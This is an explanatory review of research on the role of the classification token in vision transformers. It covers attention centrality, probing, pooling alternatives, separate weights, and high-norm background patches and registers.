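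$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_j = 1 .$$

The centrality of [CLS], $\pi_{\text{CLS}}$, is its share of the total score across all tokens. A token scores highly if other tokens attend to it, especially if they also receive a lot of attention. With 196 patches and one [CLS], an even share would be 1/197, or about 0.005.

Across 50,000 ImageNet images, the centrality of [CLS] fell from 0.458 in the first layer to 0.018 in the last in ViT-S, from 0.502 to 0.004 in ViT-B, and from 0.373 to 0.010 in ViT-L. In the last layer of ViT-B, [CLS] is therefore about as central as an ordinary patch. Centrality fell more slowly in ViT-L and jumped briefly to 0.049 in layer 21.

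The probe results for the same ViT-B show what else was happening as centrality fell.

| Layer of ViT-B | [CLS] centrality | Accuracy of a probe on [CLS] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.310 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.305 | 26% |
| 7 | 0.099 | 38% |
| 8 | 0.053 | 49% |
| 9 | 0.007 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 72% |
| 12 | 0.004 | 84% |

Class information in [CLS] grows fastest around the layers where centrality approaches its minimum. This is possible because centrality measures how much attention a token receives, and [CLS] can receive almost none while its own attention collects information from every patch. Centrality also doesn't measure readout, which in these networks still goes through [CLS].

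High centrality doesn't show that [CLS] distributes image information either. In the first layer, where its centrality is highest, the [CLS] vector is still the same for every image, so patches that attend to it get no information about the image.

The other half of the claim is that bypassing [CLS] goes with better performance, where "better" refers mainly to the geometry of the final vectors. In many well-trained classifiers, images of the same class have similar final vectors, and the class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart, a pattern called neural collapse. Krishna Kumar measures how far the class averages are from this ideal, so a smaller gap is better. The paper gives two different sets of values for this gap at the final layer.

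| Network | Final [CLS] centrality | Gap, first set | Gap, second set | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.018 | 3.420 | 0.564 | 78.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.004 | 1.679 | 0.486 | 84.2% |
| ViT-L | 0.010 | 4.173 | 0.541 | 85.5% |

ViT-B has the smallest gap in both sets, but the order of ViT-S and ViT-L differs between them. The decision margin, a related measure, is even less consistent, because ViT-B has the best value in one set and the worst in the other. ViT-L has the highest accuracy, although its [CLS] is more central than ViT-B's.

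Krishna Kumar also reports a rank correlation of about 0.89 between centrality and the gap. Three networks with distinct values can only give a rank correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the 0.89 must be based on more data points, probably from different layers. If so, it is weak evidence, because both quantities fall towards the end of ViT-B, and any two quantities that fall with depth will be correlated across layers. Krishna Kumar acknowledges that the claims are correlational because the study did not intervene in training.

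A second measure, the Information Scrambling Index, tracks how much the patches have mixed. At each layer, one decoder reconstructs a patch's starting vector from that patch's current vector alone, while another can also use all the other patches. Each receives a score, InfoX, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than a vector of zeros. The index is the difference:

$$S(\ell) = \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{all}}(\ell) - \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{self}}(\ell).$$

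A positive value means that other patches help to reconstruct a patch's original content. After the first few layers, the index stays between 0.004 and 0.009 in ViT-B and near zero in ViT-S. In ViT-L it first falls and then climbs to 0.031, which Krishna Kumar describes as "chaotic diffusion". The term overstates a small difference between two poor reconstructions, which score 0.174 with all the patches and 0.143 with one. More importantly for the claim about bypassing, neither decoder uses [CLS], so the index doesn't measure what the network does with it.

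### Heavy attention to [CLS] in the early layers

Other researchers have concluded from attention weights that [CLS] is important. In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied the image encoders of vision-language models such as LLaVA, to discard image tokens that the models don't need. For each token, they recorded the token it attended to most and the token that attended to it most. In the shallow layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and to [CLS], while [CLS] spread its attention over most of the image. In the deeper layers, the patches and [CLS] concentrated on the same few "hub" patches.

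Tong and colleagues infer that [CLS] relays information across the image. They argue that a patch has little direct contact with distant patches in the shallow layers, so [CLS] must have supplied the information that later directs the patch's attention to them.

That information could instead pass from neighbour to neighbour over several layers, or through the early heads that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found attending across most of the image. A patch may not even need the information before it attends to a hub. A head compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches at once, so patches would attend to a hub whose key matches almost any query, even if they held no information about it. Tong and colleagues also found that some tokens to which [CLS] attends strongly have short value vectors, so those tokens may contribute little.

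Interventions are also evidence against a relay, at least for class information. In Vilas and colleagues' blocking experiment, the patches didn't need [CLS] to identify the class. lrast's shuffling test on CLIP suggests the same, and CLIP is closer to the networks in question because LLaVA's encoder is a larger CLIP model. But [CLS] could still relay something neither test measures, such as the layout of a scene.

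Sun, Feng and Wang (2025) found in *EDIT* that [CLS] received more than ten times as much attention as the average patch in all 12 layers of two image classifiers, DeiT3-Small and DeiT3-Base. They regard this as an attention sink and suspect that it interferes with how the model processes the patches. Marouani and colleagues found that the normalisation step before attention reduces the similarity between [CLS] and patch vectors almost to zero, which may help attention heads single out [CLS].

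With 196 patches, ten times the average is only about 5% of the total attention. Even that is hard to reconcile with Krishna Kumar's figures. If every token gave [CLS] 5% of its attention, [CLS] would have a centrality of 0.05, about twelve times the value in the last layer of ViT-B. The two studies measure attention somewhat differently, but the main reason for the difference may well be that their networks were trained differently. So the late fall in attention to [CLS] may not be a general property of vision transformers. All of these studies find heavy attention to [CLS] in the early layers.

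The best hint that patches take something useful from [CLS] comes from *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025). In the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14, a few patches attended strongly to [CLS] in the tenth and eleventh layers, then became attention sinks themselves over the next three. These patches might be picking up image-wide information from [CLS]. But the evidence is again a pattern of attention weights, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell what passed between the tokens.

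### Which role is missing?

[CLS] still serves as the readout in the networks whose classifiers read only its final vector. Shuffling that vector in the last layer reduces their accuracy to chance.

*Gathering* also takes place, and probes detect it from the early layers onwards, but the network barely depends on the early part of it. Ghiasi and colleagues could postpone all gathering in ViT-B/16 to the last layer with a drop of 5.6 percentage points, and lrast found similar resilience to shuffling in the other base-size networks that use [CLS] for readout. These networks are therefore better described as building their answer in the patches and collecting it in [CLS] towards the end. The token holds a running copy in earlier layers, but the network can replace it.

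The [CLS] token doesn't seem to supply class information to the patches. Vilas and colleagues' blocking experiment on ViT-B/32 is the most direct evidence for this, and the CLIP result is consistent with it. Patches do attend to [CLS] in the early layers, often heavily, but they don't appear to need its information about the image's class. Designers never required [CLS] to supply this information to the patches, so the fact that it doesn't seem to do so is no sign that the token isn't working as intended.

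All these interventions used base-size networks and tested either class labels or, in Huang and Chang's case, counts. Larger networks could differ. In ViT-L, [CLS] centrality stays above 0.25 for the first eight layers, and Lu and colleagues also used a large network when they saw patches attending to [CLS]. To test whether the token acts as a relay, one could shuffle [CLS] between images in that network just before those patches attend to it, then check whether the patches' vectors change to match the other image.

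## What happens when the classification token is removed or separated?

Shuffling and patching change a network that has already learned to work with [CLS]. Designers can also train a network without the token, add it in a late layer or give it its own weights, and compare the network's accuracy with that of the usual design. This tests whether the task requires the token, but it doesn't show whether a network trained with the token relies on it.

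### Pooling instead of [CLS]

Without [CLS], the network needs another way to turn its *N* final patch vectors $x_j$ into one. Average pooling weights them equally. Attention pooling learns a single query $q$ and uses it to choose the weights:

$$z_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j, \qquad z_{\text{att}} = \sum_j a_j W_V x_j, \qquad a_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

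Attention pooling is close to adding [CLS] after the last layer. It gathers information once, and no patch can take anything from it.

Ordinary vision transformers trained on labels do about equally well with [CLS] or average pooling, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* found the same for attention pooling. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-Small, a 12-layer network, and reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet with [CLS] and 80.3% with average pooling. The difference is 200 of the 50,000 validation images, and some of it could be due to chance in training, since they give only one figure per design.

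Other networks show larger gaps. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) adds a mask to DeiT that adjusts attention by the distance between patches. *BinaryViT* (2023) studies transformers that use binary values to save computation. *LBMamba* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that scan the patches in sequence instead of using attention. *A Hidden Stumbling Block in Generalized Category Discovery* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers sorting unlabelled images into classes, some of which have no labelled examples.

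| Network and task | [CLS] | Average pooling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | 79.9% | 80.3% | +0.4 |
| DeiT-Small with distance mask, ImageNet | 80.1% | 80.7% | +0.6 |
| Binary transformer, ImageNet | 48.5% | 56.4% | +7.9 |
| Vim-Tiny (scanning), ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.9% | −2.2 |
| LBVim-Tiny (scanning), 100 ImageNet classes | 79.02% | 82.24% | +3.22 |
| Category discovery, birds | 65.2% | 69.0% | +3.8 |
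| Category discovery, cars | 56.2% | 67.0% | +10.8 |
| Category discovery, aircraft | 54.6% | 59.4% | +4.8 |

Most of these gaps have an explanation specific to the network's design. [CLS] has no position in the image, so the distance mask can't apply to it, and a network that classifies from [CLS] alone gets no benefit from the mask in its last layer. In a binary network, each final vector has little representational capacity, and *BinaryViT* estimates that averaging 196 of them increases it by up to 196 times.

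In the scanning networks, the position of [CLS] in the sequence matters. Vim scans the whole sequence in both directions. LBVim saves time by scanning the whole sequence in only one direction per layer and scanning backward only within short blocks. It reverses the sequence between layers. LBVim's accuracy was 79.02% with the token at the front, 79.60% with a token at each end, and 81.04% with one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backward scan treats [CLS] as an ordinary local vector, which weakens its summary of the whole image. In Vim, the closely related network with full scans, removing the token *lowered* accuracy. The LBVim result is therefore poor evidence about [CLS] in networks that use attention.

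Which kind of pooling works better depends on the network. Average pooling was 0.7 points better than attention pooling in LBVim-Tiny, but attention pooling was 1.1 points better in the largest version.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained ViT-B/16. Just before that layer, their method discards patches that seem uninformative, such as background, and then averages the remaining tokens, including [CLS]. On the car images, discarding patches improved accuracy by 11.3 points with averaging, but by only 0.5 points with [CLS] as the readout. They argue that one layer of attention is too little for [CLS] to collect enough information from the remaining patches. Another likely reason is that [CLS] already contains background information from attending to the full image in the previous 11 layers, and discarding patches doesn't remove it. The gap between the two readouts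 might be much smaller in a network trained throughout on images with patches removed.

### Adding [CLS] in a late layer

Touvron and colleagues suspected that the usual design uses the same weights for two conflicting tasks: guiding attention between patches and summarising the patches for the classifier. To test this, they trained versions of DeiT-Small that add [CLS] at a later layer.

| Layers completed before [CLS] enters | ImageNet accuracy |
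|---|---|
| 0 (the usual design) | 79.9% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 80.5% |
| 11 | 80.3% |

Accuracy did not fall even when a network was trained with [CLS] present for only the last layer. It dropped by 5.6 points when Ghiasi and colleagues delayed the token that long in a network trained with it from the first layer. The two networks differ in size and training, but the contrast suggests that much of the drop came from delaying the token without retraining, and that a network can learn to work without an early [CLS].

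The table is weaker evidence that an early [CLS] does harm. If an early [CLS] disturbed the patches, keeping it out of the first eight layers should have helped noticeably, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Almost all of the small improvement appeared between the eighth layer and the tenth.

In the full CaiT design, the patches pass through ordinary layers without [CLS] and then stay fixed while the token gathers information from them in separate "class-attention" layers. These layers compute a query only for [CLS], so their attention computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. With ten ordinary layers and two class-attention layers, the network reached 80.3% accuracy, the same as average pooling, with about 13% less computation than the usual design. With twelve ordinary layers and two class-attention layers, it reached 80.8%, but it had 26 million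 parameters instead of 22 million.

In CaiT, patches can never receive information from [CLS]. The model's accuracy therefore shows that image classification doesn't require them to, which agrees with the blocking experiment by Vilas and colleagues.

The advantage did not carry over when Marouani and colleagues trained a larger CaiT with DINOv2, a label-free method that has separate objectives for [CLS] and the patches. A linear classifier on CaiT's output reached 84.0% on ImageNet, compared with 85.3% for the usual design, and CaiT was also worse at labelling regions of images. The ImageNet gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points (85.2% against 85.4%) when both designs had an "attention bias", which adds learned values, the same for every image, to the keys and values in every attention head. The early [CLS] may therefore have been useful here as a fixed target for attention rather than for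 any information it held about the image, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

### Giving [CLS] its own weights

Instead of removing [CLS] from the early layers, Marouani and colleagues kept it there and processed it with separate weights. They got the idea from what ordinary networks do in the normalisation step before attention. That step, called LayerNorm, shifts and rescales each vector $x$ by its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$ to each dimension *k*:

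$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k .$$

The scales and shifts are the same for all tokens, but they can still separate [CLS] from the patches if the two use different dimensions. Suppose [CLS] is (2, 0, 4) and a patch is (0, 2, 4). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.8. Multiplying the third dimension by a quarter gives (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.2. (This example leaves out the mean and standard deviation.)

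Marouani and colleagues found this kind of separation in trained networks. Some dimensions were large for patches and almost zero for [CLS], or the other way round, and the two kinds of token shared fewer of their largest dimensions in deeper layers. In DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, the similarity between [CLS] and patches after normalisation was negative. Similarity between patches stayed positive and fell only slightly. Marouani and colleagues infer that the network uses some of its capacity to distinguish the two kinds of token, and that separate weights would free that capacity for better features.

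The design gives [CLS] and the patches separate normalisation weights in every layer, and separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers. All tokens still attend to one another. The main tests used ViT-L, trained with DINOv2 and the attention bias. Segmentation assigns each part of an image to a class. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

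| Separate weights for [CLS] and patches | Extra parameters | Average segmentation score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.5 | 85.4% |
| Normalisation only | 0.05% | 65.6 | 85.1% |
| Early queries, keys and values only | about 8% | 64.7 | 85.4% |
| Both | 8% | 66.6 | 85.2% |
| Both, plus all other early weights | 33% | 66.1 | 85.3% |

The average gain was 2.1 points across three benchmarks, with 2.2 on both ADE20K and Cityscapes. Depth estimation errors also fell by about 5%. The extra parameters use memory but add no computation, because each token still passes through only one set of weights.

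More parameters alone can't explain the improvement. Separate normalisation adds almost no parameters but provides about half of the gain, and the version with 33% more parameters does worse than the one with 8% more. The gain also depends on where the weights are separated. On top of separate normalisation, separating all the weights in the first half of the network raised segmentation scores by 1.2 points over the baseline, but doing so in the second half gave no gain over the baseline.

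The benefit is less consistent elsewhere. ViT-B gained 1.9 points on Cityscapes but almost nothing on the other two segmentation benchmarks, and ViT-H gained between 0.1 and 1.1 points. With DeiT-III training, ViT-B improved on all three benchmarks, but ViT-L did not benefit. ImageNet accuracy barely changed throughout, so sharing weights with [CLS] seems to affect the patches' local detail much more than the summary of the image.

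This is stronger evidence of conflict in the early layers than CaiT's small accuracy gains. It also suggests separating the weights rather than keeping the token out of those layers, because the shared weights seem to be more of a problem than the token's presence. Under the same DINOv2 training with the attention bias, the model with separate weights scored 48.4 on ADE20K, compared with 46.2 for the usual design and 45.3 for CaiT.

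### A placeholder that still learns

Some networks have a [CLS] token that no training objective uses. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches, run the rest through an encoder, and train a small decoder to reconstruct the hidden pixels. The objective is the squared error on the hidden patches alone. A [CLS] token can be included as a placeholder, but nothing requires its final vector to describe the image.

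The classification token ([CLS]) comes to describe the image even when it isn't trained directly. *Teaching Matters* classified each ImageNet picture using the 20 labelled images whose [CLS] vectors were closest to its own. Accuracy was 45.19% for the masked autoencoder (MAE) and 26.84% for BEiT, another reconstruction method. It was 76.06% for DINO, which trains [CLS] directly but without labels, and 0.10% when random noise replaced the vectors. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, but random weights alone are unlikely to account for 45% accuracy across 1,000 classes.

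Training can shape this [CLS] token only through other tokens that attend to it or through the weights it shares with them. The patches might therefore use [CLS] to help with reconstruction, or [CLS] might pick up class information as a by-product of sharing operations with the patches. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) gives some support to the by-product explanation. In its plots of 100 images from ten classes, clusters appeared around the ninth and tenth layers in [CLS], in the patch average and in individual patches. But this comparison is small and visual, and the result would also fit a network in which the patches use [CLS].

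The placeholder is still a poor summary. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that MAE's [CLS] gives much more attention to itself than the token does in networks such as DINO. It spreads the rest almost evenly over the patches. They measured this spread by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is patch *j*'s share of the attention that goes to patches. With 196 patches, the maximum is ln 196, or about 5.28, and MAE came close to it. Its [CLS] therefore works much like an average that includes background and object alike. Fine-tuning the network to classify images made the attention more selective. Leaving the network unchanged and learning which final patches to weight more heavily also gave better representations, so the patches held useful information that [CLS] had failed to collect.

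### [CLS] in text encoders

In text models, too, the usefulness of the classification token depends on training. BERT's [CLS] token is trained to predict whether one passage follows another, which doesn't require a general summary of a sentence's meaning. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human ratings. Without further training, the average rank correlation over seven datasets was about 0.29 for [CLS] and 0.55 for the mean of the token vectors. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better than both, at 0.61.

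They then fine-tuned a separate version of BERT on sentence pairs for each way of producing the sentence vector. On a standard similarity benchmark, the correlation was 0.87 for both [CLS] and the mean, with the mean ahead by less than 0.01. The large gap in the original model therefore came mostly from what [CLS] had been trained to do, not from an inability to represent a sentence.

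## Why do background patches store image-wide information, and what do registers change?

In many vision transformers, the tokens for a few patches of plain background, such as sky or wall, have vectors several times longer than those of other patches. These high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image, and a probe can predict the image's class from them much more accurately than from ordinary patch tokens. Researchers mostly agree on what high-norm tokens look like, but not on why they appear or whether the network needs the information they hold.

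### How the high-norm patches came to light

The LOST method finds objects in photographs without labels, using features from a pretrained network. It worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. To find out why, Darcet and colleagues plotted the attention from [CLS] to the patches in the last layer. In DINOv2, much of this attention went to isolated spots in the background. Similar spots appeared in DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, but not in DINO.

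The patches at these spots had very long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 network, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% were longer than 150. The long vectors became distinctly longer than the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. These patches were very similar to their immediate neighbours when they entered the network, so discarding their content would have lost little information.

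Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from this network to find out what they held.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
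| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The high-norm patches held less information about their own part of the image than ordinary patches did, and more about the image as a whole. Classifying an image from a high-norm patch instead of an ordinary one was only 3.2 points more accurate on ImageNet, but more than 60 points more accurate for aircraft and cars.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to identify redundant patches and use them to store and process global information. If so, a network with spare tokens should not use its patches this way. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III again with spare tokens, called registers, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches in all three.

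In DINOv2, a single register removed the visible spots from the attention maps. A probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the matching network without registers, so the register had taken over the patches' role of storing image-wide information. Ordinary patches hardly changed, and a probe could predict their position about equally well with four registers (65.8%) and without any (66.3%).

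Clearing up a small share of the patches raised LOST's success rate on one benchmark from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For that network, LOST used the value vectors, which looked clean even without registers. The matrix that computes the values seems to filter out whatever makes the patch vectors long. Registers had little effect on image classification, where the largest change was a gain of 0.5 points for DINOv2.

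### Which networks have them?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes on a wider range of networks. They counted the longest 2% of each network's patch vectors as high-norm, even if those vectors did not form a separate group.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary patch | ImageNet accuracy, high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
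| DINOv2-g | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

High-norm patches aren't limited to very large networks, since they also appear in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, which each have fewer than 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP-B had longer vectors than the larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-S is a useful control because it has no distinct group of long vectors. Its longest 2% were barely better than the rest at predicting the class.

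The loss of local information is less consistent. High-norm patches gave worse reconstructions of their own pixels than ordinary patches did in all four standard vision transformers in the table. But in OpenCLIP-B, a probe identified their positions slightly more often than those of ordinary patches (8.2% against 6.8%).

Swin and PVT process the image at several resolutions and average their patches instead of using [CLS]. They also have high-norm tokens, but these do something different. In PVT-b2, they hold less class information than ordinary patches, and a probe could read their position with 100% accuracy, which could happen if they always appeared in the same place. A high norm alone therefore doesn't show what a token does.

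Baxevanakis and colleagues also warn against assuming that bright spots in an attention map are tokens with unusually long vectors. In their example from DINOv2-L, a patch drew a lot of attention in the last layer, but its output vector was not unusually long. The warning is sensible, but the example may reflect where they measured the vector. Other researchers have found that the longest vectors in DINOv2-L shrink sharply in the last layer. That layer computes its attention before the vectors shrink, so the patch could still have had a very long vector when it drew the attention.

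### A few neurons make the vectors long

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the long vectors to the feed-forward networks. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the maximum patch norm jumped after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and right after that, [CLS] began to attend strongly to particular patches. Fewer than ten neurons (hidden units) in that step were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at layer 17 and involved fewer than 25 neurons.

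The researchers then showed that these "register neurons" determine where the long vectors appear. For each neuron, they found its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The chosen patch developed a long vector and drew attention from [CLS]. They could even arrange the long vectors in the shape of a heart. Giving random neurons the same high activations did not have this effect. Unlike the random neurons, the register neurons they examined wrote unusually large values into a few particular dimensions of the patch vector.

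The same method gives causal evidence that a high-norm patch loses its own content. CLIP can misclassify an object when the name of something else is written on it. In a set of such images, the writing caused this error 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image (7.6%).

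They also added a token filled with zeros to the trained network and moved the neurons' activity there. The patches no longer had high-norm vectors, and the added token behaved much like a trained register. LOST's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version trained with registers. A probe on the added token predicted the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches. The added token started with no image content and was never trained, so the network must already have been able to fill it with information about the image.

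### Does the network need the stored information?

Tests conflict on whether OpenCLIP retrieves image information from its high-norm patches. Switching off its register neurons without moving their activity elsewhere lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, which looks like strong evidence that it does. A further test, in an appendix to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, points the other way.

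With the neurons still off, the researchers gave every attention head one additional key and value. They took these from the extra token and averaged them over 1,000 images, so each head used the same pair for every image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

The averaged key and value can't carry any information about the particular image. The network therefore seems to have needed something fixed to attend to, and the image-wide information in the high-norm patches was unnecessary for this task. Zeroing alone would have wrongly suggested that this information was needed, as in the example of a register that adds the same vector to every image.

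Darcet and colleagues have good evidence that high-norm patches hold global information, but their probes don't show that the network retrieves it. In OpenCLIP, the network has repurposed these patches as a target for attention, and the class information in them may be a by-product.

The result might not carry over to other networks. OpenCLIP's value vectors already filter out much of what is unusual about these patches, so replacing the patches with a constant may be especially easy in that network. The test also measured only classification. A good next step would be to repeat it in DINOv2 with tasks that depend on scene layout.

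### Patches that read [CLS]

The register neurons explain how the vectors become long, but not how image-wide information gets into them. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) proposes that the patches copy this information from [CLS].

They followed three groups of patches through DINOv2-L on 100 photographs. The "rogue" group consisted of background patches that received more attention from [CLS] in the last layer than any patch on an object did. Events happened in this order:

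1. From about layer 13 to layer 15, the rogue patches attended unusually strongly to [CLS], and at the peak they gave it 0.40 of their attention.
2. Around layer 17, their vectors grew sharply longer.
3. Around layers 18 to 20, [CLS] began to attend strongly to them.

Ma and colleagues then limited how much attention any patch could give to [CLS]. With *c* for [CLS] and Ω for the limit, the new weights for patch *i* are

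$$\tilde A_{ic} = \min(A_{ic}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde A_{ic}}{1-A_{ic}} \quad (j \neq c).$$

The second part shares out the attention taken from [CLS] among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. If a patch gave [CLS] 0.4 of its attention and the limit is 0.1, all its other weights rise by half. This does not directly change the attention that [CLS] gives to the patches. The limit applies in every layer, and the groups stay fixed.

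| Limit on attention to [CLS] | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of other background patches | Share of [CLS]'s attention that goes to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

Each tightening of the limit shortened the rogue vectors but barely changed the other background vectors, which is good evidence that attending to [CLS] contributes to the rogue vectors' length. It is not the only cause in this network, because the rogue vectors were still two and a half times as long as the others after the researchers blocked all attention to [CLS].

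How much it contributes depends on the network. In the larger DINOv2-g, a full block cut the norm from 478 to 53, almost to that of an ordinary patch. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a full block cut the norm only from 109 to 89, while other patches were at about 24, so something else must produce most of the extra norm there.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why reading [CLS] would make patches resemble it. They simplify the network to attention alone, with no feed-forward steps or learned matrices, and assume that [CLS] keeps pointing in the same direction and doubles in length at each layer. Let ρ be the largest distance between any patch vector and [CLS], divided by the length of [CLS]. If every patch gives at least a share ε of its attention to [CLS], then

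$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell .$$

With ε = 0.4, the relative distance shrinks by at least a fifth per layer, and after five layers it is no more than a third of what it was. But in this model *all* the patches end up resembling [CLS]. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why only some patches become rogue or why their norms grow so sharply.

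Blocking the attention also made the patches more useful without retraining. When OpenCLIP labelled image regions by matching patches to class names, its score on one benchmark rose from 33.4 to 40.5. The success rate of an object-finding method using DINOv2-g rose from 52.4% to 62.1%, compared with 64.8% for the version trained with registers. These gains fit the idea that patches pick up misleading global information from [CLS].

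The experiment doesn't directly test what the patches take from [CLS], though. They might take information about the image, or a component of the [CLS] vector that is the same for every image and happens to activate the register neurons. Shuffling [CLS] between images at layers 13 to 15 would distinguish these possibilities.

Also, [CLS] may not be the only source, since in Vilas and colleagues' blocking experiment the class could be identified from the patches without it.

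### Why would training allow it?

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes what happens inside a trained network, as do Ma and colleagues. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* looks for the cause in the training. A label such as "dog" applies to the whole image and doesn't indicate which patches show the dog. Most patches in a typical photograph are background, and attention lets any patch take information from any other. The paper hypothesises that networks therefore learn to spread information about the object into the background and summarise the image from there, which it calls "lazy aggregation".

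To measure it, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each patch's final vector and the [CLS] vector. They checked how often the most similar patch lay inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for ViT-B/16 and 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network in which the average of the final features stands in for [CLS].

They also masked patches in the input image and classified it again. Masking the patches most similar to [CLS], up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy and improved it by up to 1.2%. Masking the same number of the least similar patches reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

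The network's features for background patches resemble the image's class, although the pixels in those patches contribute almost nothing to the classification. The class information must therefore have come from elsewhere in the image. The experiment masked patches before the network ran, so the remaining patches could have stored that information instead, at any layer. The paper treats the result as support for the claim that the network relies on background patches to store class information, but the result shows at most that any particular set of background patches is replaceable.

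Two further experiments changed the suspected causes:

- **Fewer background tokens.** Training with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16 reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. The most similar patch then lay in the box 52% of the time instead of 44%, but classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.
- **Shorter reach.** In a smaller network, the researchers restricted attention to small windows. Doing this in four layers raised the box score from 50.1% to 52.1% and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 71.7%. Doing it in every layer gave 59.8% and 63.9%.

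The window experiment is better evidence than the patch-size experiment because the score rose as the restriction became stricter. Some of the increase in the patch-size experiment could come from the smaller share of background tokens, which would make even a randomly picked patch land in the box more often.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

These explanations mostly describe different steps. In DINOv2-L, the timings from two separate groups fit together well. Patches attend strongly to [CLS] at layers 13 to 15, a few neurons lengthen the patches' vectors at layer 17, and [CLS] then attends to those patches. The training objective could explain why nothing prevents this, since a network judged on its image-level output loses little by overwriting a patch of sky.

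If attending to [CLS] activates the register neurons, blocking that attention should keep them inactive. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured norms and attention rather than the neurons' activity. The moving experiments show that activating the neurons directly can give a token a high norm even if it hasn't first paid unusual attention to [CLS]. Attending to [CLS] may be the usual trigger in DINOv2 and a minor one in OpenCLIP. It can't be the trigger in Swin and PVT, which have no [CLS] token, but their high-norm tokens behave so differently that they may have a separate origin.

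Researchers disagree about the underlying problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* treats long vectors as a symptom of lazy aggregation and gives convincing evidence that lazy aggregation can occur without them. Registers removed the long vectors from a ViT but left the box score almost unchanged (42.7% without registers, 41.5% with them). DINO has no long vectors, yet its box score was only 45.3%. The box score was also low from the start of training and barely moved, whereas the long vectors in DINOv2 appeared only after a third of training.

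But the training objective can't explain the long vectors on its own. DINO trains only [CLS], so by this account it should have them, but it doesn't. DINOv2 does have them, even though it also trains its patches by having the network predict the content of masked ones. Model size and length of training must matter too, as Darcet and colleagues found.

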